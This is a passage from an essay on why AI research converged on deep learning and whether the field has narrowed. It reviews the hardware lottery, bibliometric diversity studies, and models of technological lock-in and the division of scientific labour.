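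This argument is right about the choice of conditions, but the 2012 contest was fairer than it implies. The organisers had set the task and the measure before anyone entered a deep learning model, and supporters of other methods had competed on the same terms for two years. Most of them then switched to deep learning, evidently accepting that recognising pictures mattered and that a ten-point gap was too big to dismiss.

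Dotan and Milli also argue that the new way of testing carried political values, including the centralisation of power. They compare deep learning to golden rice, a crop genetically modified to relieve vitamin A deficiency. Even if the rice is cheap, farmers who adopt it come to depend on the companies behind it, while encouraging people to eat local plants rich in the vitamin would not create that dependence. Similarly, choosing a method that needs specialised chips can give control to whoever produces or can afford them, even if nobody intends it, because researchers come to depend on them. For large neural networks, researchers had few alternatives to those chips.

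### The hardware lottery

Most of the ideas behind deep learning were decades old by 2012. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that neural networks took so long to succeed mainly because computers didn't suit them. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Ordinary processors are good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another, but training a neural network requires an enormous number of simple multiplications. A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and produces 1,000 has a weight for each pair of input and output, so it performs a million multiplications. None depends on the result of another, so a processor that did 1,000 at a time would take 1,000 steps instead of a million.

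Researchers knew in the early 1980s that neural networks would need this kind of parallel computing, and several groups built special machines. No consumer market existed to cover the cost, which Hooker puts at $30–80 million for a new chip today, and most of the projects soon ended. Video games later created a market for graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks because they perform the same simple operation on many parts of an image at once. Researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

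Symbolic AI, the older approach based on logic and rules, had been similarly lucky in its tools. Its researchers worked in Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical expressions but make neural networks awkward to write. Hooker thinks this fit partly explains why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long. If so, convenient tools helped symbolic AI in the first period and neural networks in the third.

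"Lottery" may be too strong a word for what happened in 2012. A method that can use cheap, plentiful chips has a real advantage, and Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" advises researchers to look for such methods. The word fits better if some neglected method would have done as well on chips designed for it. Hooker admits that this is hard to establish, because nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

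Once deep learning was popular, manufacturers began to design chips for the operations that neural networks use most, so hardware was no longer an independent influence on research. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that the dominant way of doing research also shapes the tools people build. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which are meant to help programs recognise how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips.

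The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a similar software lottery. One recalled spending about 90% of their time rewriting other people's programs from scratch. Shared software libraries removed most of that work for anyone using neural networks, which made every other approach more work by comparison. The libraries also let more people enter the field, because new students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months.

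### Which causes mattered most

DARPA's choices largely explain why benchmarks spread, because the agency offered money when researchers had little. They explain much less about the rise of deep learning, because no official chose neural networks over other methods, and government lost much of its influence over the field to technology companies as deep learning grew.

Benchmarks gave researchers a reason to converge once a winner appeared. If a researcher has an 80% chance of a publishable score from adjusting the leading model and a 10% chance from developing a rival, the rival is worth a year's work only if its success would be at least eight times as valuable. The interviewees described a similar pattern, in which people rush to apply an important paper's method to every available task, partly as a hedge against riskier projects, and turn to its flaws when the easy results run out. In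 the past this usually led to a new idea and another rush. Several thought the latest cycle had gone further than earlier ones, and one complained that "everything else gets abandoned".

These interviews probably understate the losses. Everyone in the sample had published at least three papers in the area, and most worked in North America. People who left because their methods had gone out of fashion were unlikely to be interviewed.

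Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because benchmarks and several competing methods coexisted for more than twenty years. Around 2012, graphics chips and very large datasets let deep learning pull far ahead on the measure that everyone already used. Its lead on that measure was real, but the contest results don't show what other methods could have achieved with the same investment. They therefore leave unresolved Donoho's doubt about whether deep learning was uniquely suited to succeed.

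The most plausible account therefore combines these causes. DARPA's funding led the field to put accuracy above other values, new chips and data gave deep learning a large advantage in accuracy, and career incentives turned that advantage into dominance. Without the new chips, the 1990s mixture of methods might have continued. Deep learning would probably still have grown if accuracy had not been the shared measure, but researchers who cared more about explanation or using less data would have had better reasons to keep working on other methods.

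Any case for reversing the convergence has to account for what the field gained. Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers let outsiders set their agenda, and largely because they did. But some of that progress came before the monoculture. Researchers developed the models of the 1990s and 2000s under the same system of benchmarks, and millions of people still use those models where deep learning is impractical or where they need to understand the answer.

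## How far AI research has narrowed

By 2018, deep learning was far ahead of other methods in Koch and Peterson's keyword counts, but a field's topics can become more varied while its methods become more uniform. Later studies, which analysed the words in very large numbers of papers, suggest that the range of topics in AI grew until about 2017 and then stopped growing, and that language models have since made up a large share of the research. Computer science as a whole has become steadily more uniform since at least 2015. These studies measure goals only indirectly, and most cover only published research.

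### Topics up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues carried out the first large study. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020, then used subject categories and vocabulary to identify those on AI. By the first half of 2020, AI papers made up 20% of everything posted there.

They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. For example, one group contained "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". The program found 750 groups, of which the researchers discarded 193, mostly because they consisted of stock academic phrases. They then calculated three kinds of diversity:

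- Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Herfindahl index measures this, with a lower score meaning more diversity.
- Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has. It arranges the topics in a family tree and adds up the distances between branches.
- Rao–Stirling diversity combines the two. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results, which gives the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

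Klinger and colleagues treated two topics as close if they often appeared in the same papers. In a made-up example, computer vision and image generation are 0.2 apart, and theorem proving is 0.9 from both.

| Vision / image generation / theorem proving | Herfindahl | Weitzman | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of papers each | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 0.66 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| 50% / 50% / none | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

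Which field counts as narrower can depend on the measure. The field with 80% of its papers on vision is the least balanced, but the field without theorem proving has the lowest Weitzman and Rao–Stirling scores because its two remaining topics are so similar.

In the real data, balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues checked these results by changing how they identified AI papers, switching to another topic model and drawing the same number of papers from each year. They repeated each check 20 times and generally found a rise followed by a plateau, with a decline in some versions. Their charts put every measure on a common scale, which shows when diversity changed but not by how much.

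For about five years, while deep learning was taking over, AI's methods became more uniform but its topics became more varied as researchers applied deep learning to new subjects. The evidence up to 2020 shows that the broadening of topics ended, but it doesn't clearly show that the field became narrower than it had been before deep learning.

### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared AI papers with at least one company author to papers with none. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, the company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated more on advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips. Academic researchers did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics.

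The difference is less certain for individual organisations. The researchers compared 188 of them, allowing for how many papers each had published. Only five of their 18 versions of the calculation showed companies to be narrower than other organisations by more than about two standard errors, the usual threshold for a clear result. The narrowest organisations included Google, Microsoft and leading American universities such as MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The estimates for single organisations have wide margins of error, but they suggest that prestige may matter as much as whether an organisation is a company.

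Papers involving companies received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest, though the medians were only one and zero, respectively. Papers involving companies still received about twice as many citations after adjusting for year, topics and number of institutions.

Companies may therefore influence the field more than their share of papers (under 20%) suggests. But citations are weak evidence of influence over goals, since a researcher might cite a company's paper only because it describes useful software. Klinger and colleagues did not test whether researchers changed topics after citing companies or working with them. Company and academic research also overlap, because 60% of the company papers had a coauthor from a university or other educational institution.

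### Computer science from 2015 to 2025

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, including 440,000 in computer science. Instead of sorting papers into topics, they worked out what share of each paper's scientific vocabulary each term made up, then compared papers in pairs. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. For papers P and Q it is

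√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)),

where P and Q stand for each term's share in the two papers, M is the average of those shares, and the sums run over all the terms.

If one paper's terms are half "neural network" and half "X-ray", and another's are half "neural network" and half "traffic", the distance between them is √0.5, or about 0.71. More generally, if two papers share a fraction s of their vocabulary, in the same proportions, and the rest is entirely different, the distance is √(1 − s).

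Bekkerman and colleagues averaged the distance between papers in 100,000 random pairs for each year. In computer science, the average fell almost linearly over the decade, by 0.016 from about 0.98. In mathematics and physics, it hardly changed.

A fall of 0.016 is large relative to the small overlap between two randomly chosen papers. By the simplified formula, a distance of 0.98 means about 4% of the vocabulary overlaps, and 0.964 means about 7%. By that estimate, the overlap grew by roughly three-quarters.

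The fall in distance began long before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so writing papers with chatbots cannot have started it. The fall seems to have slowed slightly since about 2021. The distance fell by about 0.0019 a year up to 2022 and 0.0011 a year afterwards. This slowdown is statistically significant in the main test but not in a variant that gives more weight to the most precisely measured years. There are also only three years of data after 2022.

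Bekkerman and colleagues think computer scientists are converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. "Deep learning" rose from the 152nd most common term in 2015 to the 31st in 2025, and "large language models" went from outside the top 1,000 to 21st. Meanwhile "data mining" dropped from 85th to 239th.

Even so, AI research itself may not have narrowed. If AI grew from 20% to 50% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 25%. The average pair would become more similar even if AI research stayed as varied as before. This could explain why computer science was already becoming more uniform between 2015 and 2017, when Klinger and colleagues found that AI's topics were still broadening.

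Changes in format may account for some of the fall too. Biomedical papers also seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of that change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and conflicts of interest. They did not filter the computer science papers, where the share following the same seven-section plan rose from 1% to 19%.

Reference lists in computer science also nearly doubled in length. "Neural information processing systems", part of the name of a leading AI conference, rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms. Papers that cite the same conferences will look more alike on this measure even if they are on different topics.

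### Language models at the main conferences

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used keywords to label 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. At ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, the label "large language models" applied to 0.3% of papers in 2022 (5 of 1,651) and 9.8% in 2025 (447 of 4,547).

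In 2025, 3,720 of the 19,800 papers at the five conferences, or about 19%, had a keyword containing "language model". There were also 2,101 keywords that referred to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Researchers had published almost nothing on these models before 2021.

Because the conferences grew eightfold over the period, a topic could gain papers without taking a larger share of the field. Reinforcement learning went from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but its share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Machine translation's share of ACL papers fell, though the number of papers did not collapse. It peaked at 64 in 2019 and has stayed roughly flat since 2022, while the conference has nearly tripled in size.

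The 9.8% figure probably understates how much of ACL's research uses language models. In some counts, "large language model" and "large language models" are separate topics, and a paper that uses such a model for translation may have neither label.

New specialities are also forming within research on language models. The number of papers labelled "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, and the number on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, rose from 22 to 97. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, there were still many papers on older subjects such as optimisation, though their shares shrank.

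Other recent studies also found that some topics grew while others declined. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into more than 300 topics. Research on safety and AI agents grew quickly, while machine translation levelled off or declined. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) tracks 150 topics, of which 45 were rising, 71 stable and 34 declining. It suggests that deep learning may have overshadowed the declining topics. These counts don't show how concentrated the field is, because a few of the rising topics could account for most of the papers.

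AI's research communities remain distinct even though they share methods. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined citations among papers on language, machine learning and vision. Between 2022 and 2024, each community cited its own papers about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random from the sample. Vision papers cited language papers at about a tenth of the random rate. Yet vision researchers had adopted language models by then, so a method can spread between communities that otherwise take little notice of each other.

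### Concentration on datasets

A field can also narrow if its researchers keep testing their systems on the same data. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied which datasets AI researchers used between 2015 and 2020. The sample was 43,140 papers, according to a later summary by Koch (2023).

Charts from the study, reproduced by AIhub, show the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally and close to 1 when nearly all of them use the same one. For example, the coefficient is 0 if four datasets appear in 25 papers each, and 0.72 if one appears in 97 papers and the other three in one each.

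Koch and colleagues found that researchers working on the same task increasingly used the same few datasets, often ones designed for a different task. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) note in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that language research was an exception, because researchers there created and used new datasets for particular tasks more than average.

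Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks in language and vision. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the other language datasets combined. In vision, the top 5% appeared in as many papers as the rest. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. They estimate that the public repository they used held roughly a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that looked abandoned may still have had users.

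These studies describe the field before the boom in language models, and the popular tests have changed since. According to Xue and colleagues, use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, while tests of mathematics and general knowledge became much more common from 2023. The share of papers presenting a new dataset or benchmark rose from 10% in 2022 to 18% in the part of 2025 that their study covered. Nearly all of the ten most common topics among these papers concerned language models. Much of the growth therefore probably reflects more ways to test one kind of system rather than a wider range of goals.

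### Sciences that use AI

Some researchers have studied whether AI narrows the other sciences that use it. The best-known study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2026. In the natural sciences, researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a narrower range of topics across science as a whole.

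Hao and colleagues say they could not fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who were already successful may have been quicker to adopt AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that AI could make it easier to explore familiar areas while discouraging scientists from exploring unfamiliar ones, so its overall effect on creativity is unclear.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds a similar pattern. In most scientific fields, the five most common topics made up a larger share of papers that used AI than of other papers, by about 20 percentage points. The fields themselves may not have narrowed, though. For example, if 100 of a field's 1,000 papers use AI, and all 100 analyse medical scans because AI is good at that, the AI papers are highly concentrated, but the field may be as varied as before.

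Even if AI did narrow research in chemistry or medicine, that would be weak evidence about the goals of AI researchers. A chemist who uses a language model to search for new materials is pursuing a goal in chemistry.

### Measuring goals

The words in a paper are an unreliable guide to its goals, so measures based on them could make research goals look more uniform or more varied than they are. A paper about helping patients understand their hospital letters and one about automating AI research might both use many terms related to language models, although their goals are very different. Conversely, a paper on robot hands and one on mathematical proofs may share few terms even if both teams see their work as a step towards AGI.

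Broad labels cause a similar problem. Suppose half of all papers are labeled "language models" and ten other topics have 5% each. The Herfindahl index is 0.275. But if the language-model papers divide equally among ten separate goals, and each of the other topics is a single goal, there are 20 goals with 5% each and the index is only 0.05.

Counts of papers also leave out research that companies do not publish. Klinger and colleagues expected the missing work to be mostly applied, but their data end in 2020, and the leading laboratories have since become more secretive about their main models. If those laboratories mostly pursue AGI, the published record makes the field's goals look more varied than they are.

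Even complete records of published papers would not show how money is divided among projects. Suppose 99 projects cost $10,000 each and one costs $100 million, and each produces one paper. The expensive project accounts for 1% of the papers but 99% of the spending. Most of these studies count every paper equally, whatever it cost, which is a serious weakness here because plurality of research goals depends on how resources are divided.

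Researchers could measure goals more directly by drawing a random sample of papers from each year and having several people read each one independently. The readers would need to agree on categories beforehand, then record each project's goal, whom it was meant to help, its method and its measure of success. After checking how often the readers' answers matched, the researchers could calculate separate Herfindahl indices for goals and methods, using both broad and narrow categories to see whether the results depended on the labels.

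Xue and colleagues have already done part of the work of measuring research goals. They used a language model to extract the problem each paper set out to solve, its methods, its datasets and any details of the computing hardware. Weighting each goal by the computing power used would give a better idea of where resources go. For unpublished research, investigators would need other evidence, such as company accounts, grant records and job advertisements.

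Stated goals can mislead because researchers may mention AGI or healthcare mainly to please a funder. Investigators could check a paper's stated goal against who funded the work and what the team tested.

Researchers could also start from what people outside AI research want. Ott and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they compared the tasks that clinicians wanted AI to take over with existing medical benchmarks. They found no benchmarks for the most urgently needed tasks, such as help with documentation and administrative work. Similar comparisons in other occupations could reveal goals that AI researchers have neglected. These goals are hard to find by counting papers because few papers address them.

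## Why a research monoculture persists and what ends one

A field can stay narrow even when many of its researchers think other lines of work deserve more effort. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of how this happens. In most of them, nobody plans the uniformity, which results from researchers making individually sensible choices. Most of the models describe competing methods, so they apply only partly to competing goals.

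### Rewards that go to someone else

Acemoglu (2011) argues in *Diversity and Technological Progress* that markets favour technologies that bring gains now over those that will bring them later. Someone who improves a technology before there is a market for it often earns little, because others will have improved it further by the time anyone can sell it at a profit.

Suppose a researcher can work either on AI's dominant method or on an alternative. The dominant method has a 30% chance of stalling. If it did, the alternative would become very valuable, but by then rivals would have built on it, and its inventor would keep only a third of the value.

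| | Dominant method keeps working (70%) | Dominant method stalls (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant method | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Alternative, value to society | 4 | 30 | 11.8 |
| Alternative, inventor's reward | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |

Society would do better if the researcher worked on the alternative, which is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 30 = 11.8 on average. But the researcher would keep only 10 of the 30, and so expects 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 from the alternative. The dominant method offers an expected 7, so the researcher chooses it. The researcher would do better with the alternative only if they could keep more than 14 of the 30.

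The researcher's choice also depends on how likely a stall is. With these payoffs, the alternative is better for society once the chance of a stall exceeds about 17%, but better for the inventor only above 37.5%. If the chance is between those figures, every researcher could know it exactly and still choose the dominant method.

Acemoglu thinks having different kinds of researchers partly solves the problem, because some will choose a less profitable project that interests them. In the example, anyone willing to give up more than 1.2 to work on the alternative would choose it. This helps less if a field mostly attracts people who already share its main aim, as Salvaggio says AGI research does.

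The same gap can affect the choice of goals. A tool that helps tenants check their leases might be worth 30 to them, but if they can pay only 10, a developer may build something else. This can happen without interference from a powerful company. In the example with two methods, a single firm that could keep the full 30 would choose the alternative, so concentrated ownership could make research more varied.

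### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Drivers start out on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. Arthur warns against concluding that the winning side was better.

Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B, that improve as more people adopt them. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose people who prefer A get 10 from A and 5 from B, people who prefer B get the reverse, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value. Once A is more than five adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B choose it, so every later adopter chooses A. The same holds for B. On average, it takes 36 adoptions for one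 technology to get this far ahead, and each is equally likely to do so first.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next. After 20 adoptions, A is worth 30 to the next person, while B is still worth 8. If the first 20 people had chosen B, it would now be worth 48.

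At the start, a subsidy of just over 2 for the first person and a token sum for the second would have put B ahead. After 20 adoptions, persuading just the next person would take more than 22. Supporting a neglected method can therefore be cheap early on and very expensive later, but funders rarely know early on which method would improve faster.

People's expectations can strengthen lock-in, as Arthur (1989) notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. A student who expects most employers to use deep learning in five years has a reason to study it now. Compatibility can also strengthen lock-in. *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauges, which are more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use them. Shared software libraries give AI researchers a similar reason to use the methods others use.

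Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody manipulates their prices, so lock-in can happen without concentrated control. But a company that owned B and expected to profit from it could pay the early subsidy, then collect the gains once everyone depended on B.

Some technologies become less attractive as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the best sites for dams run out, which makes other sources of electricity more competitive. A monoculture in AI could weaken in the same way if chips, electricity or training data became so scarce that improving the dominant method cost more than developing a neglected one.

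### Dividing researchers between methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a ruler who cared only about scientific progress would assign scientists to rival methods. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, which everyone agrees is more likely to work, or build models by guesswork. If every chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, nobody builds models, and the group fails if only models would have succeeded.

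Kitcher gives each method a chance of success that rises quickly with the first few researchers and then levels off:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ × (1 − e^(−kn))

- n is the number of people using the method.
- pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited researchers.
- k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people.

With N researchers in total, and assuming that at most one method can succeed, the best number to assign to the better method is

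n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, the maximum chance of success is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, and k is 0.05. The formula assigns about 57 chemists to X-rays and 43 to models.

Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, so a crowded method becomes less attractive. If all 100 use X-rays, each has about a 0.6% chance, and the first to switch to models has a 1.5% chance. People keep switching until 72 use X-rays and 28 build models.

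| Division of 100 chemists | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|
| All use X-rays | 60% |
| 72 use X-rays, 28 build models | 81% |
| 57 use X-rays, 43 build models | 83% |

Ambition brings the group close to the best result in this case. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens offers a related defence of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this custom allocates effort especially well when a second success adds little, as with a second proof that a molecule has a certain structure. But a second flood-forecasting system may add a lot if it covers another country.

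Prizes fail to draw researchers to a method that needs a critical mass of people before it shows any promise. Kitcher models this with a curve on which the method's chance of success barely rises with the first few researchers, then climbs steeply and levels off. If model-building needs 30 people to reach its full potential, the first person to switch has only about a 0.1% chance of winning the prize, so nobody leaves X-rays. With these figures, switching improves a researcher's chance of winning only if at least eight people move together.

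Kitcher's solution is to have laboratory heads who can take their staff with them. He acknowledges that this means "a certain amount of local autocracy". One student may not benefit from leaving a monoculture, even when a director with authority over eight students would. Spreading decisions as widely as possible could therefore make some monocultures harder to escape.

Real communities have also benefited from people who kept working on theories that seemed unlikely. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better than everyone giving up. The chemist Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, just as stubbornly, but he was wrong. Kitcher thinks even this did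 chemistry no harm, because a few people gave the old theory every chance.

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, likewise found that a mixture of mavericks and followers works best in many areas of research, partly because the mavericks make the followers more productive.

AI leaderboards offer many small prizes for small gains in score. Researchers can keep winning these by adjusting the leading method, so crowding may discourage them less than in Kitcher's example. Even a perfect prize would only divide researchers among routes to the same goal, and would not draw anyone to a goal that has no prize.

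### When everyone sees the same results

Sharing results quickly can also make a field settle too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) modeled scientists who choose between options and learn from one another's results. Suppose doctors have a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better. If they all see a run of bad results from the new treatment, they may abandon it for good, but some will keep trying it if fewer of them see those results.

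In simulations of ten scientists choosing between two options, the new option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. The group settled on the new option in 89% of runs when everyone saw every result, and in 97% when each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that this advantage does not hold across a wide range of assumptions. They conclude that reducing communication is poor general advice. Zollman (2025) also says that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

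The model fits medical trials better than AI benchmarks. Bad luck is less likely to distort results on a benchmark with thousands of test cases, and anyone can rerun the test. A benchmark is more likely to mislead by favouring methods that suit the computers and data of the time, and hiding the results from half the field would not correct that bias.

### When everyone gets the same advice

Scientists increasingly ask AI systems how to do their research, and they may converge too early if they all get the same answer. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, by Sina Fazelpour, Joseph O'Brien and Hannah Rubin, explores this with an NK landscape, a model in which teams search for a good combination of decisions. N is the number of yes-or-no decisions in a research strategy, and K is the number of other decisions that affect how well each one works. The fitness of a strategy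 d, meaning how well its decisions work together, is

f(d) = (1/N) × Σ φᵢ(dᵢ; S(dᵢ)), summed over all N decisions.

- dᵢ is the team's choice on decision i.
- S(dᵢ) is the set of K other decisions that affect it.
- φᵢ is the contribution of decision i, from 0 to 1, given those other choices.

If K is 0, a team can find the best strategy by improving one decision at a time. Otherwise it can get stuck. Suppose a team has two decisions that affect each other, so N is 2 and K is 1:

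| Fitness | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Complex model | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A team that uses a simple model and a small dataset might score 0.6, the average of 0.8 for the model and 0.4 for the dataset. Changing either decision alone would lower the score, so the team never discovers that changing both would raise it to 0.9.

Fazelpour and colleagues simulated 100 research teams that each faced 20 decisions. AI could advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients. In each round, a team either copied its most successful neighbour, asked the AI or tried changing one decision on its own. It kept the change only if its fitness improved. The AI recommended the ten settings used by the most successful team in the community, without accounting for the asking team's other ten decisions.

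The advice helped when the two groups of decisions were largely separate. In the main simulations, each decision's contribution depended on that decision and nine others. When at least eight of these ten were in the same group, low to moderate use of the AI left the community better off. With seven or fewer, the AI helped little at best, and heavy use did harm.

The advice made teams' strategies 25% less varied on average during the search. This hurt teams because they copied the current leader before anyone had found something better, and spent time on advice that did not fit their other decisions instead of exploring. The effect was worse for more capable communities. When teams could assess 15 of the 20 decisions themselves, early gains from the AI often turned into losses by the end, whereas a small gain remained when they could assess only five.

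Nearly every simulated community, including those without AI, ended up with a single strategy. The outcome therefore depended on how much the teams had explored before they agreed, not on agreement alone. Defenders of AI's convergence could argue that the field explored enough before 2012.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the AI recommended the settings of a team picked at random from the top tenth. This helped only when the two groups of decisions were largely separate. In the other, the AI recommended the single change that would help each team most, which worked for a much wider range of problems. But this personalised system had perfect information about each team and the effect of every change. A real system would have to estimate both, and scientists would have to write down habits they may never have put into words.

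The model probably understates the damage from bad advice, because its teams recognise bad advice immediately. It has no companies, prices or rivalry, so it shows that uniform advice can narrow research without anyone intending to control it. A company that ran a widely used adviser could go further, for instance by recommending methods that ran best on its own computers.

### New ideas against tuned rivals

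Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that a newcomer to AI research often has to introduce a new idea and match the scores of established methods at the same time. Researchers have spent years tuning those methods, and the newcomer has to recreate much of that work to make a fair comparison.

Suppose a method scored 75 on a benchmark when it was new and now scores 88 after years of tuning. A new method that scores 80 does better than the older one did at first, but reviewers see that it is eight points behind. They could reject it even if they had no prejudice against new ideas and no company told them what to accept.

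The bias can also favour new methods, as it did in metric learning, where researchers tuned them with more compute than the old ones. A new method's inventors have a reason to make older ones look weak. The disadvantage Lotfi and colleagues describe is therefore most likely to affect an approach that needs different software, training methods and hardware, because its inventors can't overcome that disadvantage by tuning alone.

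In machine translation, for example, researchers had tried neural networks by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s. Neural systems beat them on benchmarks only once data, computing power and training methods had improved enough. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of the neural approach, but object that relying on benchmarks can delay such changes.

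Neural networks in general were similarly neglected while support vector machines were popular. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, a design that helps a program retain information while it reads a sequence. Its citations grew slowly for about a decade, but it later powered widely used voice assistants.

Some of the necessary ideas came from outside AI. The calculation that now trains neural networks appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in a 1974 thesis while trying to forecast politics. Lotfi and colleagues compare this to exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. An idea can be reused this way only if someone preserves it until it is needed.

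These examples are all ideas that eventually succeeded, so they don't show how many neglected ideas deserved more support. Researchers may have divided their effort reasonably in the 1990s, when neural networks were no more accurate than their rivals. Ten times as many people working on neural networks might have made faster progress, or they might have had to wait for the same graphics chips.

Lotfi and colleagues don't want to abolish benchmarks. They propose several changes to how the field judges and supports research:

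- Conferences could rank papers separately for novelty and performance, and accept the best from each list. A paper that scored 9 for novelty and 3 for performance would lose to one that scored 7 for both if reviewers averaged the scores, but it could still top the novelty list.
- Reviewers could choose at random among papers of nearly equal quality, and treat strong disagreement as a possible sign of an important new idea.
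- Funders could support exploratory work for a limited but longer period and check afterwards what it had produced.
- Conferences could give criticism of benchmarks its own place, and reward reviewers who engage seriously with ideas.

Long-term funding addresses the cost of catching up most directly, because conference acceptance doesn't pay for three years of tuning. A novelty ranking could also become another score that authors chase by making familiar methods sound unusual.

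In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes reducing the resources that the comparison itself requires. Researchers would state an idea, work out what pattern it predicts in a modern system and design an experiment to look for that pattern. At present, reviewers often treat size and complexity as signs of depth, which Diaz-Rodriguez calls the "complexity premium". This favours large laboratories, because they can combine big experiments with elaborate theory.

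One example is mixup, which trains a program on blends of two pictures. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, the correct answer is also 70% cat and 30% dog. If the idea is right, the program's output should change smoothly as one picture fades into the other. A small laboratory can test this without beating the best score on any leaderboard. Such tests would help ideas that show a clear effect at small scale, but would help less with a method whose main advantage appears only with a thousand times more computing power.

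Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe innovations that never happened. They compare their case to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. This is a good reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't show how much to spend on it. A funder deciding whether to give 5% or 50% of its budget to unfashionable methods would still need estimates of their chances of success, like those in Kitcher's model.

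### Famous scientists and their fields

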